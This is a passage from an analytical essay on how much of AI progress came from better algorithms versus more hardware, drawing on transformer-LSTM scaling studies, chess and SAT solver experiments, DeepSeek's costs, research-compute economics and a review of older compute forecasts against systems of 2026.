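Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach suspected that looking for a single annual rate was a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions responsible for the gain.

They began with ablations on a small modern transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The largest increase, 87%, came from moving the point at which the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them manageable back to its older position. An older rule for adjusting the parameters during training increased the compute needed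 by 67%, and an older way of marking the order of words increased it by 44%. An older version of the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input added 17%, and older schedules for the training steps added less than 5%.

Even these modest figures overstate the combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, though the separate results implied 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and ways of splitting text into tokens kept the total below a factor of 100.

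To find the rest of the 22,000, they trained models of different sizes. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they put this at 1.9. For the remaining error, their fits to training compute C were

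transformer: error − 1.9 ≈ 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: error − 1.9 ≈ 39.7 / C^0.067

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To match a transformer's error, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one. Removing four of the smaller improvements together changed the transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so they helped small and large models about equally.

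Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other inventions together contribute 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,400. The first two inventions help more at larger scales, and they account for 88% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude. On these fits, an LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4, to match a transformer trained with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute.

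The exact factors are uncertain. The final experiments ran on eight graphics chips in three days, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485 to about 36,000. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do less badly. It is also unclear whether developers followed the older advice on model size before 2022. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three times as many tokens as the study's formula gives for that amount of compute. But the two scale-dependent inventions accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

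It also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which method is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without inventing anything. Compared with LSTMs, its methods appear to become 63% more efficient each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the measured progress is zero. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to new ideas may therefore have come from the transformer's advantage growing as training budgets increased.

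### Could insight have replaced the hardware?

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, an amount of arithmetic that a good desktop processor of 2008 could do in one to twelve days. Yudkowsky thought a human-level mind could run on that kind of machine. Moore's law would have improved hardware 32-fold in ten years, so even in the most productive decade in the field's history, a researcher working at that scale gained less from algorithms than from chips. If algorithms had improved 22,000-fold at every scale, someone with a single computer would have benefited as much as Google, and the view that insight matters more than hardware would look fairly good.

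Small experiments can also make an important idea look unimportant. A researcher who compared transformers with LSTMs only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement, but not one equivalent to hundreds of times more compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team that reviewed the literature says that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is evidence against the idea, which Yudkowsky took seriously in 2008, that a small team could succeed with a few deep insights. It also supports his later case for restricting large clusters, since a cap on compute would slow the search for better algorithms as well as training runs.

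None of this rules out a very efficient program for small machines. Developers with growing budgets looked for and found methods that make good use of large budgets. Someone who had spent the same effort on getting the most out of a desktop computer might have found others. Yudkowsky had argued from the growth of the human brain that better algorithms make additional hardware more valuable. The transformer is a clear example, and it led to the rush for computers that his argument implied.

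Economists who model AI progress have begun to revise their formulas accordingly. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms increase an AI's abilities only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The paper treats it as conclusively established that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales, but experiments on models of a few million parameters can't support that much certainty. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* more cautiously calls the pattern weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. Ho notes that AI improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data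 than by inventions that need ever larger training runs.

### Can old methods reach new results at any price?

All these rates assume that the old method would reach the new result if given enough compute. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in December 2021 in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about biological anchors. Shulman had written there that hardware accounted for more of AI's progress than software did. Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method of classic game programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of additional compute. She also asked whether support vector machines, a popular learning method before deep learning, could equal the best image classifiers if they had the same photographs and unlimited compute. Her last example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn its users' remarks into questions, and she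 asked whether a chatbot of that style and any size could compete with GPT-3.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, beyond which returns diminish steeply. Within the old algorithm's range, a new one may need only about ten times less compute to perform as well. The new algorithm's main benefit is that its range extends further, so performance can keep rising with compute as it did before. On this view, it makes sense to credit compute for most of the progress, because researchers keep finding new algorithms in time to use it.

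Kosoy saw that this made invention look easy, as if researchers always found the right algorithm soon after the hardware for it appeared. She also doubted that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across completely different algorithms. If it did, she thought, it might justify using the brain or evolution as an upper limit on the compute needed, but not the anchors Cotra weighted most heavily, which extrapolate from the neural networks of 2020. Those networks might soon reach the limit of what they could do, and the compute needed by whatever replaced them might grow with size in an entirely different way.

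Xu proposed converting each year's compute into its equivalent with 2020 methods, using a ratio that rises smoothly over time. He conceded that the original estimate in 2020 units could be as wrong as one in "1950-watt-equivalent". Kosoy asked what such a unit meant if 2020 methods would need an astronomical amount of compute to produce transformative AI. Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she was asking what the quantity meant rather than how large it was.

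Her objection is correct as a matter of definition. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new algorithm as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance, and they note that this factor may not exist if the old algorithm stops improving as compute grows. ELIZA is an example, because it doesn't learn and more compute wouldn't improve it. Their experiments support Xu's claim better where both methods learn. At the small scale of their first comparison, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, close to Xu's order of magnitude. The LSTM kept improving throughout the range they tested, though more slowly than the transformer. Cannell had suggested in the same discussion that important advances change how steeply performance rises with compute. But nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^25 FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating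 the LSTM's curve, which might flatten well below that scale.

This problem is less serious for Cotra's estimates than it would have been for an estimate made in 2012, because her reference year came after the transformer and developers still use transformers. Some of their models also allow the comparison that Kosoy asked for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. OpenAI's earlier models without reasoning had also improved on that test as their compute increased, so Ho could estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match it. He got a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or a factor of somewhere between 40 and 4,000 over the five years between the two models. Nobody can make this comparison for a task that only reasoning models have managed, unless somebody trains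 a much larger model without reasoning.

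## Separating the effect of hardware from the effect of insight

Between 2010 and 2026, the leading AI developers bought more chips, hired more researchers and found better methods at the same time, so a trend line cannot show which of these factors caused the progress. Shulman conceded this in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about biological anchors, after Kosoy had questioned his emphasis on hardware. But Shulman said other evidence could separate the effects of these factors, including experiments that run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones.

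### New chess programs on old computers

Chess suits such experiments because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and everyone measures strength on the same scale, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a careful test. He wanted to distinguish better software from software that is better only because programmers designed it for bigger computers. He asked how little compute a new program would need to beat an old one running on the old hardware, and how much the old program would need to beat the new one running on modern hardware.

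Hippke, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, had already answered something close to the first question in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. With only 68 MIPS, it still played at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850. A home PC with a 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, so by that figure better programming eventually reduced the compute needed to play like Kasparov by a factor of about 40,000.

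This supports McCarthy's criticism of Deep Blue's brute-force approach, but Deep Blue used an unusually large amount of computing power. Hippke estimated that, measured against the best programs on ordinary computers of the time, better software had brought a gain of two to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to a little over ten years of hardware progress.

Christiano's reading of Hippke's measurements, given in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, is less favourable to software. He considered what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which a program called Fritz won. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won using about 50 times less compute. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less. The second figure is plausible, since Stockfish examines about 6,200 positions a second on a 1995 Pentium and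 71 million on a good home processor of 2021. The 50-fold gain from software took about twenty years, so the compute needed halved every three and a half years, much more slowly than Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition.

Christiano concluded that software matters far more than hardware if the target is instead the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach that level however much compute they get. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried to measure such a gap by running Rebel 6.0, an old version of a program that was among the strongest for decades, on a modern computer against a current Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much.

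The chess engine Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became only eight times faster in that period. Giving the old version eight times the compute closed 189 rating points of the gap. That was half the gap according to an independent rating list and 30% according to the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke therefore credited software with 50 to 70% of the improvement, although he had tested only fast games.

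These results fit Xu's description of algorithms that eventually stop benefiting from more compute. Hippke reports that the first doublings of compute add about 300 points each, those in the range of normal play about 70, and later ones 30 or less. Older programs reach these diminishing returns at a lower level of play. A moderate amount of extra compute makes up for their worse methods when the target is modest, but the amount needed grows enormously near their ceiling. The share of progress due to hardware therefore depends on the level of performance chosen. Nobody has yet reached the level of transformative AI, so it is more like the 2015 level of play as seen from 1995 than the 1995 level. For such a target, a forecaster who counts only hardware may be assuming that more compute will bring a program to a level it can never reach.

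Shulman, by contrast, said that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, and he took this as evidence that much software work consists of adapting to bigger computers. Charlie Steiner, another commentator, objected that Stockfish beats historical programs even with the same resources, except on computers so old that it doesn't fit in memory. Hippke's data partly support both views, since Stockfish was better on every machine he considered, but by less on the slowest ones.

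Part of the software gain also came from compute. Christiano warned that programmers had obtained some of a modern program's chess knowledge by using large computers to play or analyse huge numbers of games. He therefore preferred Stockfish 8, because later versions judge positions with a trained neural network. Stockfish 13 is one of those later versions, so Hippke's 32-fold gain came partly from training compute. A person in 1994 with a 486 and a copy of Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov, but it is much less clear that a person with only the 486 could have written the program.

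Critics of Christiano's proposal doubted that findings from chess apply to much of AI. One pointed out that chess programs had improved slowly, through many small, chess-specific tricks, and that people choose chess for such studies because its progress was steady. In other fields, a single idea has made an impossible problem easy. The factor of 50 is therefore a poor guide to other problems, but there is no reason to think that the dependence on the target is unique to chess.

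### Logic problems and handwritten digits

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar contest with programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They gave solvers from 1996 to 2003 a computer of 2019, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 a computer of 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. These are the numbers that the best solver of each generation managed:

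| | Computer of 1999 | Computer of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues compared the 106 problems solved by a new solver on an old computer with the 93 solved by an old solver on a new computer, and concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone added 20 problems and the new solver alone added 33, but the two together added 122. More than half of the improvement appeared only when the new solver ran on the new computer, and it makes little sense to assign that part to either one. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the total for the oldest solver, Grasp, only from 73 problems to 76. All these figures measure problems solved rather than compute saved, and a set with easier or harder problems would have given a different split.

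Neural networks allow the same kind of test. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip code digits. It had fewer than 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Judging by the size of the network and the number of images it processed, training took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, several million times less than AlexNet's. The original images seem to have been lost, so Karpathy used shrunken images from a later collection, and his version misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits.

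Karpathy then applied what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. He changed how the network's answers were scored, used a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, shifted the training images by a pixel at random, and randomly switched off part of the network during training. These changes cut the errors from 82 to 32. The network was no larger and no slower to use, but it needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken the 1989 workstation nearly twelve days. After that he ran out of easy improvements. Several later inventions mainly help much larger networks, and he concluded that someone who took modern knowledge back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

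Karpathy also tried the old methods with about seven times as many images, which reduced the errors to 54. Combining the extra images with the modern methods reduced them to about 25. More data is only partly an alternative to hardware and insight, because training on it takes more computation. He passed the larger collection through the old network 100 times, about thirty times as much training as in 1989. The original workstation would have needed three months for this.

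### A language model on Windows 98

In *Running Llama on Windows 98*, EXO Labs, a company that wants AI to run on any hardware, describes running modern language models on an old PC it had bought for £118.88. The machine had 128 megabytes of memory and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*, a 350-megahertz processor. A model with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second. Both have the same basic design as Meta's Llama 2. In the company's demonstration, the smaller model wrote a short story.

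A story generator is far less capable than a general assistant, though it would have astonished the PC's owner in 1998. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) points out that very small models can write coherently if their training and task are narrow enough. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, EXO Labs estimated a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, or about three hours for a 100-token answer. It extrapolated this speed from a test of part of the model, because the whole model did not fit into memory.

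The demonstration covers only the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. By the usual rule, training the 15-million-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 9 × 10^16 FLOP. At the old PC's speed of about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, training would take more than ninety years. Someone in 1998 who had thought of the transformer could have run this model at home, but would have needed other computers to train it and still more to find out that the design was worth using.

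### The compute used to find better methods

All these experiments take a finished method back in time. To judge how far insight could have replaced hardware, we also need to know how much compute it took to discover the method. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that discovery takes a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, experiments used most of the company's compute that year, even when the total includes serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR, cites a similar proportion for the OLMo 3 family of models.

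OpenAI's budget can also be read as showing that research used less compute than training. News reports gave figures for 2024 of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for research compute. Taken literally, research used only a third as much as training. Epoch AI says it is unclear what the two categories mean. It instead added up the likely cost of the final training runs behind the models that OpenAI released, and got about $500 million. The reports and the estimate are compatible if most of the $3 billion paid for trial runs and for models that OpenAI never released. Epoch's reading seems better founded because it starts from known models instead of an accounting label, but its estimate has wide error bars.

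Some of this spending does not produce insight. Denain and Wu's category includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company decides not to release. Still, companies with some of the world's best-paid researchers choose to spend billions on experiments. If more thinking could replace those experiments at a lower cost, the companies would probably hire more people and rent fewer chips.

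Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one replaces the other. They used a standard formula from economics, in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily a company can exchange compute for researchers. With equal weights, the formula is

research effort = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × researchers^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

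Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of researchers and one unit of compute, then expands to a million units of researchers without adding compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, its research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is ½, its research effort never quite doubles, because the researchers don't have enough compute to run their experiments. These values are only illustrations, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

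To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to that change by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. Their first calculation gave σ = 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

The second calculation assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

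The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the literal reading of OpenAI's 2024 budget and assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was merely a different constant. The second is especially sensitive to such a change because it depends on the number of large experiments a company can run. That number is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption makes it the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the problem. In the later estimate, which Cheryl Wu wrote with Denain, the final runs are the small part of the budget.

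The second model is closer to the finding that some methods show their value only at large scale. The first allows for the possibility that careful people can learn a lot from small experiments, as they sometimes do. The true value may also differ between kinds of research, since testing a faster way to run an existing AI model takes much less compute than testing a new design for a large one.

### DeepSeek

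DeepSeek is the most famous case of insight apparently making up for scarce hardware. American export rules kept the most capable chips from Chinese companies, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which perform as many operations per second as the H100 but move data more slowly. Epoch estimates that training V3, which was released in December 2024, took about a sixth as much compute as training GPT-4 and a hundredth as much as training Grok 3, which came out two months later. DeepSeek put the cost of renting the chips at about $5.6 million. This is plausible, because the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for other Chinese companies give a cost between $3 million and $19 million for a run of this size.

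Many people concluded that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to find better methods, and that American companies had been wasting theirs. This is partly true. V3 was a strong model, and its developers worked hard to get more out of limited hardware.

But the $5.6 million covers only the final run, as DeepSeek stated. If that run took the same share of the budget as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole effort cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough at best, because those shares cover all the models a company released over about a year. The saving in training compute was also less surprising than it looked. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sixfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat that rate.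 If the higher estimates of the yearly gain are right, DeepSeek only matched the trend or fell behind it.

DeepSeek could also learn from the companies ahead of it. Denain and Wu list several ways for a follower to avoid expensive experiments: reading publications, hearing rumours, studying a competitor's model, training on its outputs, or knowing that something can be done. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese companies had collected answers from its Claude models on a large scale. MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges, and DeepSeek had collected fewer. This doesn't establish that V3 depended on such data. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax also don't clearly show that followers spend a smaller share of their budgets on experiments, because Z.ai's proportions resemble OpenAI's.

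DeepSeek is good evidence that skilled people with fewer chips can follow the leaders closely, but weak evidence that they could have gone first. It is also an odd example of progress without much hardware, because training V3 took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. DeepSeek is short of chips only relative to competitors that have even more. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

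### When AI does part of the research

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to improve its own program without waiting for better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition under which something similar would happen now. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help in finding better algorithms could keep speeding up progress while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Under their assumptions, it could if

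return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term is a ratio of percentage growth rates. The first, for example, is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. If the product of the terms is below 1, each round of improvement contributes too little to the next, so progress slows unless somebody adds chips or people.

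They measured capability with Epoch's index and found that the condition holds if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, about 60% of what is needed. By this calculation, insight still can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, even with AI's help. They call the calibration tentative. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think the effect has been rising.

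A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent the effect from rising far enough. If capable AI systems and experiments are strong complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, each improvement in the AI's ability will add less to research than the one before. The opposite shortage is possible too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed

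human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which must be below 1, describes how well one research task can replace another. If σ is ½, automating half of the tasks can at most quadruple what the same people achieve, and automating 90% can raise it at most a hundredfold.

Compute budgets are growing quickly, which could relieve the shortage of experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this figure includes compute for serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers, and they ask the companies to publish it.

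## The old estimates beside the systems of 2026

Whether the old estimates were too low or too high depends on how close the systems of late 2026 are to being transformative, and the evidence on that conflicts.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of people's work.

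Figures from inside the AI companies are far lower. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data that Google and OpenAI have published on their own staff's use of AI. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the chart gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. On real tasks at the same success rate, he gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap exists because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

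On the other hand, AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that since October 2025 the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capability index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. Either they exaggerate, or the company speeds up much less than its individual employees do.

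The doubling is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. When METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people achieve 1% for about $2,500.

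Forecasts are just as divided. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully take over its own development. He also quotes Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

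The systems of late 2026 do not meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI or Karnofsky's test of full-time work, because AI has not made the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year and people still do most jobs. Transformative AI may be two years away or twenty. The difference matters mainly for judging the higher estimates, since developers have already exceeded the lower ones.

### Running compute

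The leading companies keep the size of their models secret, so the comparison has to start from an open one. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral (2025), has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. Mistral has since replaced it with a newer model, Large 4. Suppose Large 3 writes 50 tokens a second, well above human reading speed, and stores each parameter in 8 bits:

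2 × 41 billion × 50 ≈ 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

675 billion × 8 ≈ 5.4 × 10^12 bits

This is more than 5,000 times the 10^9 bits that Turing allowed for the imitation game. But five minutes of conversation may need a much smaller model. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, 10^9 bits would hold 250 million parameters, more than GPT-1 had and fewer than the largest GPT-2. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls GPT-2 arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs and credits the much later GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation. Developers have since learned to get more out of small models, so Turing's storage estimate may be off by less than a factor of 5,000.

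He was much further off on speed. He thought a computer of 1950 was probably fast enough, and those machines carried out roughly a thousand instructions a second. Even at one token a second, about as fast as a person types, Mistral Large 3 needs 80 million times that speed. McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough was also too low an estimate. If one instruction did the work of one FLOP, the PDP-10 would have needed almost a day to produce each token, even with enough memory.

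Moravec's estimates are much closer to the 4 × 10^12 operations per second that Mistral Large 3 uses. His figure for the whole brain rose from 10^12 in 1976 to 10^14 in 1998. He also told Hanson in 1998 that human intelligence needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. The model uses two-thirds of a trillion bytes. Bostrom's range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second is 25 to 25,000 times higher than the model's speed, but the model cannot do everything a person can, so the gap doesn't make his range an overestimate.

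The 1996 desktop computer in Yudkowsky's guess is at least 20,000 times too slow to run Mistral Large 3, and a good 2008 desktop is 40 to 400 times too slow. His guess was about a human-level mind, which presumably needs a better program than Mistral Large 3. Nobody has come close to writing such a program for a machine that small, so his guess was far too low for known methods, though it remains untested for methods nobody has found.

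An estimate based on running one copy of one open model may be too low for transformative AI. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens on a question that a person would think about for a minute. To finish in the same minute, Mistral Large 3 would have to write 167 tokens a second, which takes 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The strongest closed models may also be larger. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, which is still less than Moravec's figure for the brain. At 167 tokens a second, it would need 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than Moravec's figure.

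Developers can also set many copies of a model to work on one problem. Twenty-five copies of Mistral Large 3 use as much compute as Moravec estimated for one human brain, and 25,000 use as much as Bostrom's upper estimate. If 25,000 copies do the work of a large research institute, Moravec's estimate was too high, but if it takes that many to do one scientist's job, Bostrom's upper estimate was about right.

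Counting operations also leaves out memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a company needs nine of them to store Mistral Large 3's 675 gigabytes of parameters, even though the arithmetic for one copy would take up less than half a per cent of a single chip's time. Together the nine can perform about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, ninety times Moravec's estimate for the brain. A company can use this speed by serving many users at once, but someone running a single copy at home would leave most of it idle. The gaming card on which Byrnes hopes to run the equivalent of a brilliant scientist is about twenty times as fast as Mistral Large 3 requires but has only a twenty-eighth of the memory.

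Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and the lower part of Bostrom's range therefore remain plausible for the first transformative systems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s looks much too high. It would mean one person's work takes at least as much computation as running 25 million copies of Mistral Large 3.

### Training compute

Moravec and Bostrom gave no total for training, but their estimates of the brain's speed imply one. If a machine learns for as long as a person does, about thirty years or 10^9 seconds, the totals are

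Moravec: 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP

Bostrom's upper figure: 10^17 × 10^9 = 10^26 FLOP

OpenAI exceeded the lower total with GPT-3 in 2020, and xAI exceeded the higher one with Grok 3 in 2025. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 5,000 times the lower total and five times the higher. Grok 4 was still not transformative, even though its developers had far better methods than were available in 2020.

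The result is firm for Moravec's figure but less certain for Bostrom's. If the estimate of Grok 4's compute were ten times too high, the model would have used only half of Bostrom's total. But companies have since trained larger models, and the biggest run of 2026 may have used up to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Moravec also imagined training a robot's program on a factory computer, which would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations a year. That is closer to Grok 4's compute than his other figure, but Grok 4 still used about 160 times as much.

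Neither man predicted these totals, so it would be unfair to count them as failed predictions. But they do show that someone in 2000 who read *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and planned for a machine that learns as efficiently as a child would have planned for too little compute, even if Moravec was right about the brain. Current methods need far more experience than a child does.

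Research compute has grown beyond anything the early writers described. Turing imagined sixty programmers working for fifty years, and the Singularity Institute hoped to build a self-improving AI with donations. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, $10 billion buys about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4. Much of this compute serves customers, but if even a tenth of it went into experiments, Anthropic used more research compute in three months than xAI used to train Grok 4.

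### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast is easier to check because she published her inputs. She expected a company to spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast was close, though two errors may have cancelled out. In 2022 she concluded that a dollar would buy almost ten times as much computation as she had first thought. At that price, training Grok 4 would have cost only about $130 million, far less than the $1 billion she expected.

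Her forecast went wrong on effective compute. Alexander relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025, which compared Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements. Many of its criticisms apply to Cotra's model too. By these figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to

(10.7 / 3.6)^5 ≈ 230

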